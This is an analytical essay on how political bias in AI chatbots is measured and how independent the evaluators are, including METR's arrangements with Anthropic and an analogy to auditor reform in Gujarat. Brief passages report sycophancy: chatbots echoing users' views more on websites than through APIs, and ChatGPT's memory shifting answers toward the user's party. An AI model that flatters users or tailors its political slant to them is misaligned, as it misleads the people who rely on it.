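| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 40% | 12 | 25% to 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 7% | 2 | 2% to 21% |

With only 30 questions, the gaps between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek and between Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance, though the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is unlikely to be. The Post asked every question five times and got fairly stable answers, which reduces the concern about flukes in single answers. Repeating the questions doesn't make them more representative of American politics.

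Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, including when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model offered an argument for conquest, and many readers would prefer a one-sided answer to that question.

### What the developers replied

Google told the Post that it could not reproduce the one-sided answers. OpenAI said in a statement sent after publication that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and said that Claude usually has more room for context.

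*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone outside these companies, repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and got similar results with the Post's instructions. Those instructions included the word limit, writing at a ninth-grade level, and not giving "the essay" a title. The author then removed them in stages.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
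|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeat with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions, fringe questions left out | 16% | 0% |

For the last row, the author kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. That left 95 answers per model, from 19 questions asked five times each. The rule is sensible because it excludes right-leaning answers that few Republicans support, such as a war of conquest, but the author chose it after seeing the Post's results and in order to rebut them. The author also used OpenAI and Anthropic models as graders, although the OpenAI grader matched the Post's labels in 178 of 180 cases.

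Anthropic's objection is therefore well supported, since the word limit alone accounts for more than half of Claude's one-sided answers in the repeat. The objection is not a complete defence, because Gemini gave both sides in 30 words. A tight limit means a model has to leave something out, and Claude more often left out the conservative argument.

OpenAI's reply is weaker because the Post had published its instructions, and someone else got the same result with them. OpenAI may have tried the questions in the ChatGPT app without the instructions, which would have produced far more balanced answers, but in its statement in the article, OpenAI doesn't explain what it tried. Google's reply matters little because only two of Gemini's 30 answers were one-sided.

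The LessWrong author also had the final set of answers graded more strictly, because the Post's method would count an answer as balanced if it mentioned both sides, even if it treated one as the obvious winner. Under the stricter standard, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29% of Claude's. All of Claude's answers gave right-leaning views real consideration, but 21% of GPT-5.5's did not. The Post overstated how much the models slant under normal conditions, but it was right about the direction.

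### Writing tasks in Swedish

GPT came out as the most balanced model in a much larger test in Sweden. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, took 107 policy proposals, most of them from quizzes that help Swedes choose a party. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a policy brief, and presented it in three ways: plainly, as a good idea and as a bad idea. For each of six models that makes

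107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts,

or 148,302 in all. A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the texts into five grades from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

When the researchers presented a proposal plainly, at least half of GPT's texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues. The same was true of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 issues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 31 and Grok 4.3 on nine. On 50 issues, at least half of Grok's texts argued only in favour of the proposal. The models refused 0.9% of requests, which agrees with OpenAI's finding that refusals are rare.

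However, the plain version was not entirely neutral. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites support. Two proposals on gender show the effect, on a scale from −2 (opposed) to 2 (in favour).

| Proposal | Grok | Average of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | 0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | 1.92 | 0.79 |

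The other five models supported both proposals, although one proposal would extend legal recognition and the other would undo a reform. Their scores probably reflect the wording more than any view on gender. Grok gave the conservative answer both times, and it was also more supportive than the other models of deporting dual citizens and imprisoning children.

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the average distance between each model's positions and those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measure can also mislead because every party position counts as ±1 or ±2. A model that scored 0 on every issue would be closest to whichever party held the mildest views, even if it agreed with none of those views.

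The headline of Chalmers University of Technology's press release for the study, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), is too confident because failing to find a party preference does not show that a model is in the middle. The researchers also had not finished checking their AI grader against human readers on the 540 texts they had set aside for this.

Results from Sweden may not carry over to the United States either. The writing tasks come from *IssueBench* (2025), an earlier test in English. *IssueBench* compared the models' positions with US voters' opinions on 20 issues and found the models closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of them. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that political context explains part of the difference, since Sweden is generally further left than the United States on matters such as tax and welfare.

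### When ChatGPT remembers the user

All the tests so far question a model without giving it any information about the person asking. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations, and researchers at Princeton tested whether this changes its political answers. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes their audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, which the researchers conducted in the four days before the midterms.

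A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the Senate candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and how to vote. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side) without being told whether memory was on.

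With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. ChatGPT made only two outright recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised.

The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but the design is strong. It compares each person's answers with memory on and with memory off, so a judge that consistently leaned left or right would not distort the difference. The shifts for Democrats and Republicans go in opposite directions, so if users are split evenly between the parties, the shifts cancel out and an average over all users shows no bias. A developer that sends each test question to a model with no memory will miss the effect.

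### Tests that force a choice

Other outside testers have measured which side a model takes when forced to choose. In 2025, Promptfoo, which OpenAI later bought, gave four models 2,500 political statements and told them to agree or disagree in a single sentence, without hedging. An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). All four models averaged left of centre: GPT-4.1 at 0.745, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.718, Grok 4 at 0.655 and Claude Opus 4 at 0.646.

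These scores show a leaning that ordinary users may seldom see, because the instructions rule out the balanced answer a model might normally give. Promptfoo's scale also measures whether answers lean left or right, not whether they praise or criticise, so Grok's lower score on topics about Elon Musk's companies shows only that its answers were less left-wing. The score does not support Promptfoo's claim that Grok was unusually harsh on those companies, which would have been strong evidence against a developer favouring its owner.

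In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) ranked 20 chat models by combining four measures of political bias: their answers to political quizzes, the similarity of their vocabulary to that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, the slant of their policy proposals, and how warmly they wrote about public figures. The models tended to lean left on all four. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash were the most biased, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the sixth least biased. The Manhattan Institute published this report, so it is probably the study that Anthropic's chief executive cited in October 2025. The results support the claim that Claude was not unusually biased, though Rozado still found that it leaned moderately left.

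Quizzes can themselves be slanted. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) counted 36 right-leaning statements and only 20 left-leaning ones in the Political Compass test. A model that tended to agree with statements would therefore score to the right, so the imbalance does not explain a leftward score. The paper also warns that the result depends partly on who the model takes the questioner to be.

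AI graders can add a slant too. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A similar bias could inflate the left-leaning scores in Promptfoo's test and in part of Rozado's. It can't explain the whole pattern, because the people in the two large public studies also saw a left lean.

European quiz results are similar. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that every chatbot in a Danish study scored at or left of the centre on a quiz from the 2022 general election. In the United States, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* used quizzes to test seven chatbots and concludes that all except Grok had not changed much in response to Washington's political shift. This is some evidence against the idea that developers retrained their models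 to please the Trump administration.

### The same models, different verdicts

The next table shows Anthropic's test alongside three outside tests. The model versions differ between rows, so models are best compared within a row.

| Test and measure | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: even-handed pairs | 89% | 94% to 95% | 97% | 96% |
| Promptfoo, 2025: position from 0 (right) to 1 (left) | 0.745 | 0.646 | 0.718 | 0.655 |
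| Washington Post, 2026: answers with left-leaning arguments only | 80% | 43% | 7% | 40% |
| Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026: issues with mostly balanced texts, out of 107 | 77 | 31 | 43 | 9 |

GPT did worst in the first three tests and best in the fourth. Answer length probably explains much of this reversal. The Post allowed 30 words, while the Swedish researchers allowed several hundred. In the LessWrong repeat, GPT-5.5 became much more balanced once the limit was removed. The language, questions and model version also differed.

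Anthropic and Promptfoo both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini passed 97% of Anthropic's prompt pairs but leaned further left than Grok or Claude when Promptfoo forced it to take sides. Hall's respondents saw Grok as the most left-leaning major model a few months before it scored 96% on Anthropic's test. These results are compatible because a model can argue both sides equally well and still lean one way when it has to choose.

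When outsiders run a test that resembles Anthropic's, they get results closer to Anthropic's. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site that uses Claude, gave 36 pairs of opposing prompts to two of the models that Anthropic reports as 99% even-handed. Graders from Google and Alibaba judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. The confidence intervals run from 82% to 100%, so the results are consistent with a true rate of 99%, but also with one of 92%. A stronger check would use Anthropic's own 1,350 pairs.

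### The API and the app

Some disagreement may come from whether testers use a model through its API or its chat website. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini both ways. They turned memory off, along with tools such as web search where possible. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. The typical gap, regardless of direction, was 6.5 points, and adding system prompts leaked from the apps hardly changed it, reducing it to 6.4.

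The models' rankings also differed between the API and the website. On a general knowledge test where all the models scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.11. The top four models in Anthropic's test were similarly close, at 94% to 97%, so their order might also be different in the apps.

None of these tests was political. The closest was a test of sycophancy, the habit of siding with whoever is asking, and it produced the largest gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on the website than through the API. If political answers behave similarly, tests through an API will understate how much chatbots echo their users' views. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that the website and the API ran the same version of each model, so some of the gaps may come from differences between versions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) adds that companies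 often update models without announcing it, so a model can change while its name stays the same.

Claude's poor result in the Post's test came mostly from the Post's own instructions. The Post used the API and replaced the developers' instructions with its own, so Claude answered without the directions on political balance that users of Claude.ai get. The lack of those directions explains little of the result, because Claude gave one-sided answers only 9% of the time in the LessWrong repeat, where it had no instructions of any kind.

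None of the studies above asked the same political questions through both an API and an app, so the size of this gap for political bias is unknown.

### The gap that remains for OpenAI

Anthropic's score is easy to reconcile with the outside results because it measures something else. OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile because OpenAI also scored answers to open questions, and it found little bias except on charged ones. In the LessWrong repeat, 16% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments and 73% leaned at least slightly left, even under the conditions most favourable to the model.

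OpenAI tested GPT-5, not GPT-5.5, but a new version is not the only possible explanation. A low average score can also hide a mild and consistent lean. Suppose 73% of answers leaned slightly left and OpenAI's grader gave each of them 0.1 for bias, while the rest scored 0. The average would be

0.73 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07,

which is about what OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 models. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing how many answers leaned left, how many leaned right and how far.

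OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of bias raises a similar problem. If 16% of the answers to contested policy questions are one-sided and OpenAI's grader would flag each of them, both figures can be right only if such questions account for no more than

0.0001 / 0.16 ≈ 0.0006

of all responses, or about one in 1,600. That may well be true, but outsiders can't check, because they don't know what people ask. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an earlier essay, made this point and called on AI companies to publish transparency reports about how people use their products. OpenAI holds the best evidence on how often users meet political bias, and only OpenAI can examine it.

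### Why a worse outside result doesn't prove a sponsor effect

Ordinary design choices can produce gaps as large as any between the developers' results and their critics'. In the LessWrong repeat, one person testing one model got results ranging from about 80% to 16% just by changing the instructions and the list of questions. So when a developer reports a better score than an outsider does, self-interest is not necessarily the reason. Outsiders also disagree with one another, as GPT's results in the Post's test and the Swedish one show, and they have interests of their own.

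Rankings are more informative than raw scores because they don't depend on the scale. If Anthropic's test favoured Claude, Claude should rank higher there than in outside tests. The order in Anthropic's test was Gemini, Grok, Claude, GPT, and the Post's test of newer models produced the same order. Claude and Grok were too close to separate in the Post's test, and the difference between Grok and Claude's better model in Anthropic's test could have been due to chance. Promptfoo placed Claude nearest the centre, higher than Anthropic did, while the Swedish study placed it behind GPT and Gemini. Together, these rankings give no sign that Anthropic tilted the comparison towards its own models.

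The outside tests can't rule out a subtler influence on Anthropic's choice of measure. Its main measure is equal help with opposing requests, on which most leading models score above 90%. A measure of how models answer open questions would have given most of them, including Claude, a less favorable result. Anthropic may have chosen its measure because it thinks equal help matters most, because the results looked good, or for both reasons. The outside tests are equally consistent with all three explanations, and separating them would require the kind of study proposed earlier for measuring a sponsor effect.

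OpenAI tested no rivals, so even a comparison of rankings is impossible. Its models had the largest perceived slant in the first Stanford and Dartmouth study, leaned furthest left in Promptfoo's test and gave the most one-sided answers in the Post's. OpenAI's announcement could not have shown this, though a company that only wanted to track its own progress might also have left rivals out.

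## What makes an outside evaluator independent?

An outside evaluator is independent if nobody with a stake in the result chooses the evaluator, pays for the work, controls access to the model or edits the report. Few evaluators of AI models fully meet that standard, and outsiders often have commercial or political interests of their own. The best evidence that these conditions matter comes from pollution audits in India, where changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

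### Outsiders have interests too

Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* calls for certification by "independent assessors with no financial stake in the outcome". Forum AI has a financial stake in that proposal because it sells evaluations of AI models. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), it charges a monthly fee and supplies data that AI companies can use to train their models on delicate questions. A developer could therefore buy training data from Forum AI and then have it assess the resulting model. Forum AI's $3 million in starting capital included money from the venture fund of Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine.

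Forum AI's experts include Larry Summers, a former Democratic Treasury secretary, and Kevin McCarthy, a former Republican Speaker of the House. That mix may offset partisan bias, but it does not remove the commercial interest, and some of the experts own shares in the company.

In May 2026, Forum AI published a study of more than 3,100 questions put to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. If only answers with factual errors failed on accuracy, then at least 54% failed only on bias or choice of sources. Those two criteria depend most on the evaluator's judgement, and Forum AI benefits from a high failure rate because it sells the remedy, though the finding may still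 be right.

Promptfoo published its test of political bias in 2025, and in March 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it was acquiring the company. The purchase casts little doubt on the earlier test, which found OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to be the most left-leaning of four models. But any new Promptfoo test that covers OpenAI's models would be a first-party evaluation of them.

Promptfoo's test also contains mistakes unrelated to ownership. Promptfoo names GPT-4o as the original grader in one place and GPT-4.1 in another, while its sample settings specify GPT-5. It also claims that GPT-4.1 favoured itself, because GPT-4.1 placed its own answers 0.03 further left than the other graders did. But GPT-4.1 placed all the models' answers about 0.04 further left, so it didn't treat its own answers differently. Anyone can find this error because Promptfoo published its figures.

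The Washington Post has had a content partnership with OpenAI since April 2025. Under the agreement, ChatGPT shows summaries and quotes from the newspaper with links to its articles (OpenAI, 2025). The Post disclosed the partnership in its article on chatbot bias (quoted in Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*). The newspaper is also linked to OpenAI's competitors through its owner, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT* points out that Amazon has its own investments in AI, including a large stake in Anthropic.

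These interests conflict with each other, and OpenAI's model did worst in the Post's test. Choosing a different newspaper might not have helped much, since OpenAI already had similar agreements with more than 20 publishers, covering over 160 outlets.

Think tanks and advocacy groups have political interests. MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of a conservative media watchdog, disputed OpenAI's report that GPT-5 was less biased. It cited a study by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that ChatGPT rated left-leaning think tanks above right-leaning ones. The institute was judging how ChatGPT treats organisations like itself. Brookings, which many people place left of centre, warned when introducing its own test that pressure to make chatbots more conservative would be alarming. Each group chose a question that suited its concerns, although Brookings reported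 that most chatbots had not changed much.

A government evaluator would have conflicts of interest too. The federal government buys language models and, under memo M-26-04, requires them to be neutral. It also seeks to regulate them. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy under which chatbots whose answers reflect "ideological objectives" may break consumer law, according to Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*. The proposal also covers training a chatbot to avoid answers that discriminate against particular groups. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Many political questions are also about the administration, so a federal evaluator would be grading answers about its own superiors.

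Dismissing all of these evaluators would be a mistake, because none would be left. A result that goes against the evaluator's interest, such as the Post's result for OpenAI, deserves more weight than one that serves it. If a result serves the evaluator's interest, readers need the prompts and answers to check it themselves.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, heavily polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Until 2009, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed certification, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report.

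The safeguards didn't work. Among factories that reported what they paid, the average audit fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely read them.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

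| Feature | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The factory chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Source of payment | The factory | A central pool |
| Average payment | About 24,000 rupees | 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight | Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay in the second year |

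The engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

To check how honest the ordinary audits were, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old rules. On average, auditors there had reported emissions 0.30 standard deviations below the colleges' readings. In 29% of cases, they falsely reported that a pollutant was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than an obvious violation.

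Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Auditors' readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, closing at least half of the gap. The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, who faced the heaviest penalties once the regulator could trust the reports.

The same audit firms reported more truthfully when the factory no longer chose and paid them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, so it was not simply a result of the new system attracting more honest auditors.

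The researchers introduced all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Back-checks would be weak if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired, random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of the work, and higher pay without back-checks would leave room for bribes.

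### What an AI version would need

The closest parallel in AI is a developer that hires a company to test its model. A version of the Gujarat reform would require developers to pay into a common fund, which would assign a qualified evaluator at random and pay the evaluator a fixed fee. Another evaluator would then rerun a sample of the work.

Cost should not be a serious obstacle for the automated part. Promptfoo collected 10,000 answers from four models for about $280. Human graders would cost much more, but still very little compared with a developer's revenue. Finding enough qualified evaluators may be harder. Random assignment does little good if there are only two to choose from and both want consulting work from the developers.

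Back-checks would also be less conclusive than in factory audits, because nobody can measure the "true" bias of an answer the way an engineering college can measure the smoke from a factory's boiler. A back-check could show that an evaluator had run the wrong prompts or graded too generously under an agreed rubric, but not that the rubric was fair. The evaluator and the back-checker would therefore have to work from a definition of bias and a set of questions that the developer had not chosen and could not change after seeing the results.

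A small back-check would also miss subtle leniency. Rerunning a fifth of Anthropic's 1,350 pairs gives 270 pairs. For a model that scores about 95%, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 270) ≈ 0.026,

or 2.6 percentage points, if the pairs were independent. That is nearly as large as the gap between first and fourth place in Anthropic's comparison. But if the fund kept records, back-checks of ten evaluations by the same company would reduce the margin on its average error to about 0.8 points. An evaluator that was always slightly generous would then stand out.

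### Why honest auditors side with their clients

Some of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their readings were false, but auditors can also favour a client without meaning to. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore's *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the same ambiguous accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined that a firm doing business with the company had. Those who imagined working for the company were 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules.

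The auditors had no real client who could pay or fire them. They only had to imagine whose side they were on, and the accounts were ambiguous enough to support either reading. Political answers are ambiguous in the same way, so a grader who has spent months with a developer's staff might sincerely come to share their view of what counts as balanced.

Duflo and colleagues mention this research as a challenge to their own approach, because better incentives would not help if such loyalty were impossible to overcome. Better incentives did help in Gujarat. But an auditor who records a false pollution reading can decide to stop, whereas an evaluator who sincerely considers a slanted answer neutral may not know there is anything to correct.

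Credit ratings show how business interests can affect an evaluator's judgement. Most rating agencies charge the company whose debt they rate, but some charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared one agency of each kind on the same companies. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of one agency where an internal monitoring team judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades.

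An AI developer could divide the work in a similar way, with one team that trains and promotes the model and another that tests it and reports to someone else. This could reduce the pressure on the testers, though they would still work for the developer.

### When disclosure backfires

Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure, the simplest response to a conflict of interest, can make matters worse. In their experiment, one person saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance and guessed its value with advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high.

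When advisers had a reason to inflate their advice, they suggested about $20 on average if the guessers didn't know this and about $24 if they did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses rose from about $17 to about $18. Advisers earned more when they disclosed their conflict, and guessers earned less. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the expected discount, and they may have felt less guilty once they had given a warning.

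Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Disclosure therefore seems most useful when the person can still give up the conflicting interest. An evaluator can refuse consulting work from a developer, but a developer can't give up its interest in its own model.

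Disclosure also doesn't let readers correct for a conflict of interest. The Post told its readers about its partnership with OpenAI, and Anthropic says openly that Claude graded Claude, but readers still can't tell whether to adjust the score by one point, by ten or not at all. Disclosing the interest doesn't answer the objection to the developer's role, though it is still better than hiding it, especially since journals and companies often omit even that much.

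### Facebook, Instagram and "independence by permission"

The largest experiment in outside political research on a technology company took place during the 2020 US election. Meta, then called Facebook, worked with academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University. The company chose the two leaders, who recruited the other academics.

The project had strong protections. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics, who registered their plans in advance and had final say over the papers' content. Meta could object to the release of private or legally protected information but could not suppress findings just because it disliked them.

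*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones for some consenting users. After three months, these users had spent less time on the platforms and seen more political content, but their political attitudes had barely changed. Meta welcomed this result, because critics had blamed its algorithms for polarisation.

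The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who could report on it freely. In *Independence by permission* (2023), Wagner concluded that the research was rigorous and that the academics had made good use of their freedom, but advised against using the project as a model. Meta's employees handled the raw data, and the academics depended on them to explain what data existed, so they couldn't ask for records they didn't know about.

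In a later dispute, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had introduced emergency changes around the election to reduce the spread of unreliable news. These changes overlapped with the feed experiment. The experiment may therefore have measured an unusually careful version of Facebook's algorithm, and its result may not apply to other periods. Although the academics could write whatever they liked about the data, Meta still controlled the system that produced them.

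An AI developer can change a model's system prompt or replace the model while an outsider is testing it, so the evaluator needs a fixed version of the model, or at least a record of every change.

### Five questions about an evaluator

These cases suggest five questions to ask about any outside test: who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who grants access, who may edit or block the report, and who checks the evaluator. The table applies them to the cases above and to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

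| Question | Ordinary audits in Gujarat | Reformed audits in Gujarat | 2020 election studies | METR's work on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The factory | Chance | Meta chose the leaders | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central pool | Meta paid the costs, not the academics | Anthropic did not pay for METR's model evaluations |
| Who grants access? | The factory | The regulator required it | Meta | Anthropic |
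| Who may edit or block? | The factory could hire someone else | Nobody with a stake | Academics had the final say, with limits on private data | Anthropic could edit summaries or redact confidential information |
| Who checks? | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges | An official observer | Critics and other researchers, informally |

The reformed audits did best because a regulator could order the factories to cooperate. In the other two cases with outside researchers, the company could have declined to take part.

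These questions matter more for some tests than for others. A researcher who buys ordinary API access and publishes without asking anyone does well on most of them, because the developer did not choose the researcher, pay for the work or see the report before publication. Such a researcher can still be partisan, and cannot see the developer's unpublished runs or real user conversations, so the most independent evaluators tend to have the least access.

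### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR publishes the terms of its evaluations, which makes them unusually easy to assess. METR (2026) reported that it tested Claude Opus 5.5 without pay and had ten business days of API access. It wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR (2026) reported the same terms for payment and editing in its November summary on Claude Mythos 5.2.

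The lack of payment removes one source of pressure, but METR still needs Anthropic's permission to test models before release and can't do this work if it loses that access. Anthropic's right to edit the text is a more obvious weakness. METR could refuse to sign off on a text it considered misleading, but readers can't see which sentences Anthropic changed. Small changes in wording can matter, as when Anthropic described two models that had outscored Claude Sonnet 4.5 as similar to it.

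METR has had a comparable arrangement with OpenAI. Lucas Sato of METR listed several details that METR removed from one report after OpenAI reviewed it, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. Sato also defended the review as reasonable for a public report that was not meant as robust formal oversight, which is fair but concedes that the report is not an audit.

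Anthropic gave METR much more access in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its findings, and stated that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could not veto the six evaluators' findings. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that Anthropic supplied equipment and office space and could require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

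A developer's right to redact can matter a great deal even without a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but have to rely on METR's account of what it shows.

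Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. One reason is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also objects to METR's social ties with employees of AI companies. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules for accountants would disqualify people with such ties. Bazerman and colleagues' experiment gives this second objection some support, since the auditors in it sided with clients they had only imagined.

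METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) reviewed part of the report and published its finding that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. It also published the original and updated versions of its review, with an account of the differences. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to publish these. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, but one critical review can't show what METR would do if criticism threatened its access.

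None of this work concerned political bias. METR's tests of Opus 5.5 were about AI research and did not assess whether the model had any particular alignment properties. In its system card for the model, Anthropic cites outside testing on AI research but relies on its own tests for political even-handedness.

Terms stricter than METR's would be easier to meet in a political bias test than in a safety test. The strongest reason for redactions is that details about research methods could help competitors or criminals. A question about the minimum wage and the model's answer would help neither. A developer might reasonably want to protect users' conversations or delay publication until a model's release, but it would have little reason to edit the evaluator's text or withhold the prompts.

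### Do the new audit schemes cover political bias?

Political bias is at most a side issue in the main audit schemes for AI. Six companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, pledging to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (December 2026) that the companies had until 31 December to hire them. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The standards could include political neutrality, which the administration cares about, but the commitments announced so far are mainly about safety.

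A company that hires its own auditor under the accord would be in much the same position as a factory under Gujarat's old rules. The quality of the audits would depend partly on whether the company can replace an auditor who gives it a bad report.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes this as the first such state requirement. Like similar laws in California and New York, the law, SB 315, covers severe safety risks and how developers manage them, so an auditor could probably complete the required work without asking the model any political questions.

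In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues (2026) propose more ambitious audits with a similar focus. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. This approach could be extended to political bias, because it involves checking a developer's claims against the evidence. An auditor with that access could count how many times the developer ran a bias test before publishing a score, which outsiders currently can't do.

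Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is ready even for safety, because companies seldom make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the most serious risks. Political bias also lacks an agreed definition, but some claims about it are specific enough to check now. For example, Anthropic says that three of its models scored 99%, and an auditor with the prompts, grader and settings could check this within days.

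Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important, as well as access, EconoTimes reports. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter, since it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator. Her point is still sound, and repeatability is especially useful for political tests. If anyone can rerun a test, readers depend less on the first evaluator's independence.

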